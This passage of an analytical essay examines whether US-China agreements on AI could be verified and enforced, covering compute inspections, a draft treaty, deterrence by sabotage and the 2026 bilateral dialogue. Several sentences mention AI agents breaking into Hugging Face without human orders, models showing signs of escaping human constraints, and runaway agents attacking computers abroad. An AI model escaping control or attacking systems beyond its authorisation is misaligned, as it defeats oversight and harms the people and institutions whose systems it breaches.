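Suppose journalists and whistleblowers would expose American cheating 80% of the time and Chinese cheating 30% of the time. With g at 4, the United States would comply and China would cheat, as the objection predicts. But if inspectors could raise the chance of exposing Chinese cheating above 50%, China would comply too. The stakes are harder to change. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would dominate the world believes in effect that g is enormous, in which case hardly any inspection would be good enough to deter cheating.

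A free press can also reveal a secret programme too late. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, in a project that began in 1997 and ended before the article appeared. The government called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union broke the same treaty on a vastly larger scale, so openness probably did make a difference. But about four years of secrecy could be long enough to decide a race to AGI.

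### Why arms control is rare

If two rivals each halved their armed forces, they would be about as safe as before, and richer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom do this because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

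A government that refuses inspection may be hiding weakness rather than cheating. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The United States used the inspections to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, which were among the targets when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for mutual surveillance flights in 1955, when it had far fewer long-range weapons than Americans feared.

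Satellites eased the problem by letting each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The 1972 agreement between the superpowers froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit the warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke another treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. But satellites couldn't show what was growing in Soviet fermenters, and Western governments learned the scale of the germ weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

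A large data centre is as easy to see as the radar, but its computations are as hard to see as the contents of the fermenter. An inspector who goes inside could copy the code and learn where the power and cooling systems are, which would help a saboteur. China has another reason to refuse. Much of its compute seems to come from smuggled chips, so an honest declaration would reveal the smuggling and might lead American investigators to the smugglers. An agreement would probably have to include an amnesty for chips already in the country.

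### Which governments keep their word?

Jessica Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that autocrats, like democratic leaders, can be punished at home for backing down from a public threat or promise. This punishment is called an audience cost. Weeks reasoned that if a leader would face it, other states should take his threats more seriously and be less likely to respond with force. In data on military disputes, she found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in this respect. In many one-party states, senior officials can act together to remove a leader who embarrasses them. This is harder under personal rule, because the leader controls the people who might remove him.

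China has moved towards personal rule since Weeks wrote. Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals ranked just below Xi in the command of the armed forces. Even if the party elite could still punish Xi for breaking an agreement, it might not want to. Weeks studied public threats, and officials who would resent a failed bluff might not object to secretly breaking a promise to the United States, especially if it brought them AGI. American voters might not object if their own government did the same to China.

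Chinese negotiators can also reasonably question whether an American president's commitment will outlast the next election, because a new government may not want its predecessor's agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In 2019 it left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

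Autocracies also withdraw from agreements, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that autocracies became more likely to break their military alliances when a new leader with different domestic supporters took power, while democracies didn't. The study covers agreements between allies, though, and the American record with rivals looks worse.

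Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because it warns the other side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which was short compared with the years it takes to build missile defences. In AI, the whole gap between the two countries is about six months.

### What inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. The main methods would miss different kinds of violations.

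| What to check | How | What inspectors would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip totals | Declarations, factory sales records and random counts | Chips that smugglers delivered before the counting began |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and visits | What the chips are computing |
| Power use | Grid records and heat images | Small sites, and sites with their own generators |
| Training runs | Logs that inspectors can test | Runs on undeclared chips |
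| Developers' research | Evaluators who work inside the company | Projects that managers or officials hide from them |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit explains how inspectors could check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of every large run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They would then repeat small parts of the training to check the records. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used for a forbidden run, checking 300 declared chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could repeat the training on computers that both governments had examined and that reported only whether the records matched.

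The chips would need new software for this. Beijing questioned Nvidia in 2025 about hidden tracking and would be unlikely to trust American software. Washington would be just as suspicious of Huawei's software.

Amodei wants companies to accept evaluators who have the same access as employees. This is a good way for a country to check its own developers, but no government would give a rival's officials that access, because they could steal the model. A compromise could follow the treaty on medium-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what left each plant but couldn't watch the workers build the missiles. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly measure the power going in and the data passing in and out.

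Limiting the data that passes between buildings would make it harder to combine several small sites into one large one. But engineers are learning to train models over slow connections. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on separate groups of chips that exchanged about 500 times less data than usual.

Hidden sites are a serious weakness in an agreement on limits. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, working at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in under ten months. It would need 15 to 20 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Judging by SemiAnalysis' estimate of how much power smuggled chips in China need, there are enough of them for at least 75 such sites. American intelligence would probably find some of these sites, but it would have to find nearly all of them to make a tight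 limit safe.

Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 6.4 × 10²⁵. Small hidden sites might gain less, because later research suggests that many improvements work best at large scale. But inspectors can't detect a new method from photographs, and a few people are enough to devise one.

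A large secret project employs many people, any of whom might talk. That is part of the reason to trust an open society to comply with an agreement, and to hope that spies can check whether a closed one is complying. But as AI systems do more of the research, a government may soon be able to run a secret project with only a handful of engineers and a data centre that supposedly serves customers.

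### A draft treaty that would stop everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for universal limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming dangerously more capable but let people keep using existing models.

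The draft prohibits training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² and let inspectors monitor them. These limits are very low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the draft would allow for a new model.

Anyone who owned chips with the combined power of more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered group of that size could hardly break the main limit by itself. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

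Because better methods would undermine these limits, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It relies on imperfect ways of detecting such research, including intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblower protection. Members could respond to a suspected violation with inspections and sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or attack a data centre, even in a country that hadn't joined.

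A very low limit has a large advantage over one just below the danger level, because a cheater has further to go. The Iran nuclear deal was based on the same reasoning. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react if Iran broke its promises.

For AI, that margin has shrunk. Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that more capable models could make it less effective. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research. A limit on new training wouldn't stop a government from secretly using thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better methods. The agreement would therefore have to limit both the use and the training of powerful models, which requires more intrusive inspection.

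The difference in accountability between the two governments matters most for the research ban. China could order its scientists to stop immediately, but it couldn't easily prove to the United States that it hadn't exempted its army. An American ban would be public, but courts might block it for violating free speech. The political will for an agreement is still missing, as Scher and colleagues concede it was in 2025.

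### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without signing an agreement. They expect a state that sees a rival about to gain control of the world through AI to sabotage the project. If every government expects this, they argue, none will try to gain control that way. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

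Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that ruin a training run, then escalate to open attacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this situation, because data centres are large and fragile. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear what they would attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

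Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be stable. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate against an attack that everyone can see. Deterrence by sabotage requires a government to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's software will be able to do next year. If the government waits too long, the rival's AI may be able to defend itself, but if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary product.

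Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments would judge a rival's progress by signs such as the number of chips it has. They could miss a breakthrough that needs few chips, or believe one had happened when it hadn't. The effects of sabotage don't last either. Destroying a data centre might delay a project by a year, but its engineers would still know how to build the model and would have more reason to hide the next site.

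Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that nuclear deterrence also had vague limits and still worked, and that a government unsure of a rival's reaction may be more careful. That is a fair answer to some of the doubts about red lines, but it doesn't address the difference in what each country can see. Chinese intelligence can learn a good deal about American AI from newspapers, lawsuits and published tests, while American intelligence has much less to read about secret Chinese projects. China could time sabotage better, so the threat would mainly deter the United States. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs inspections almost as much as a treaty does.

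It could also lead one state to blame another by mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without orders from anyone at OpenAI. If similar agents had shut down a Chinese data centre, Beijing might have concluded that the American government was carrying out the strategy.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

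Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Their accounts agree on the substance, perhaps because there is little of it, but differ in small ways. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence", as does the Chinese government's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government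 promised one "in November 2026".

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. By mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

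They also disagree about where the talks should lead. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

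During Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within days he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, kept preparing for the next round.

The Chinese side seemed to want details. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, people close to the Chinese negotiators were cited as saying that September had left too little time for specific issues, which would wait until November. The commentary suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a government fails to report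 one. It also relayed a California state senator's idea that California could try cooperation first, since Washington might be slow.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had reported that the two countries would share testing methods at a dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. But Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account of their meeting, mentions no separate round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

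Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but records no agreement on military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account. Neither side has explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

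### The Qiushi essay

Some of the strongest recent evidence that Chinese leaders might want limits comes from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In November 2026 it published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

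Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the leadership favours, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise the subject, but it doesn't commit China to anything. A warning about shared danger also helps Beijing argue for international rules, which could slow the American companies that are ahead. But if the party's leaders do fear losing control of AI, they have the selfish reason for caution that Tegmark describes, and self-interest is a better basis for an agreement than trust.

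### Which agreements could hold?

An agreement between governments that are not equally accountable can survive if secret cheating would gain them little, or if outsiders could detect it without help from anyone inside the country.

| Agreement | Gain from secret cheating | What a rival could check | Likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods for controlling AI | Small | Whether the methods work | Yes |
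| Human control of nuclear launches | Small | Almost nothing | Probably |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Small to moderate | Whether a warning came before visible damage | In part |
| Human control of all major military operations | Large if AI fights faster | Almost nothing | Not in a war |
| A limit on the largest data centres | Large | Buildings, power and declared chips | Only with inspections |
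| A ban on advanced AI research | Possibly decisive | Very little | No |

The incident channel is worth having even though China would probably hide some incidents. It would be most valuable when runaway agents from one country were already attacking computers in the other, which nobody could hide. The first country's government would then have good reason to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack and to share what it knew about stopping the agents. It would have much less reason to report an escape that did no damage abroad, although the other side's developers would learn the most from such reports.

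A channel between rivals also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Naming the officials who will staff the channel and testing it every month would require no new trust, and would quickly show whether either side takes it seriously.

A limit on large data centres is the most ambitious agreement that inspectors could plausibly check. It would slow the biggest American and Chinese projects without requiring either country to reveal its methods, and the United States could offer to relax specific export controls in return for an honest count of China's chips. The limit couldn't prevent small secret projects, so it would have to leave each side confident that the other couldn't win with whatever it might be hiding. That becomes harder the longer the two governments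 wait, because better methods let a small site do more and each new shipment adds to the chips that inspectors must find.
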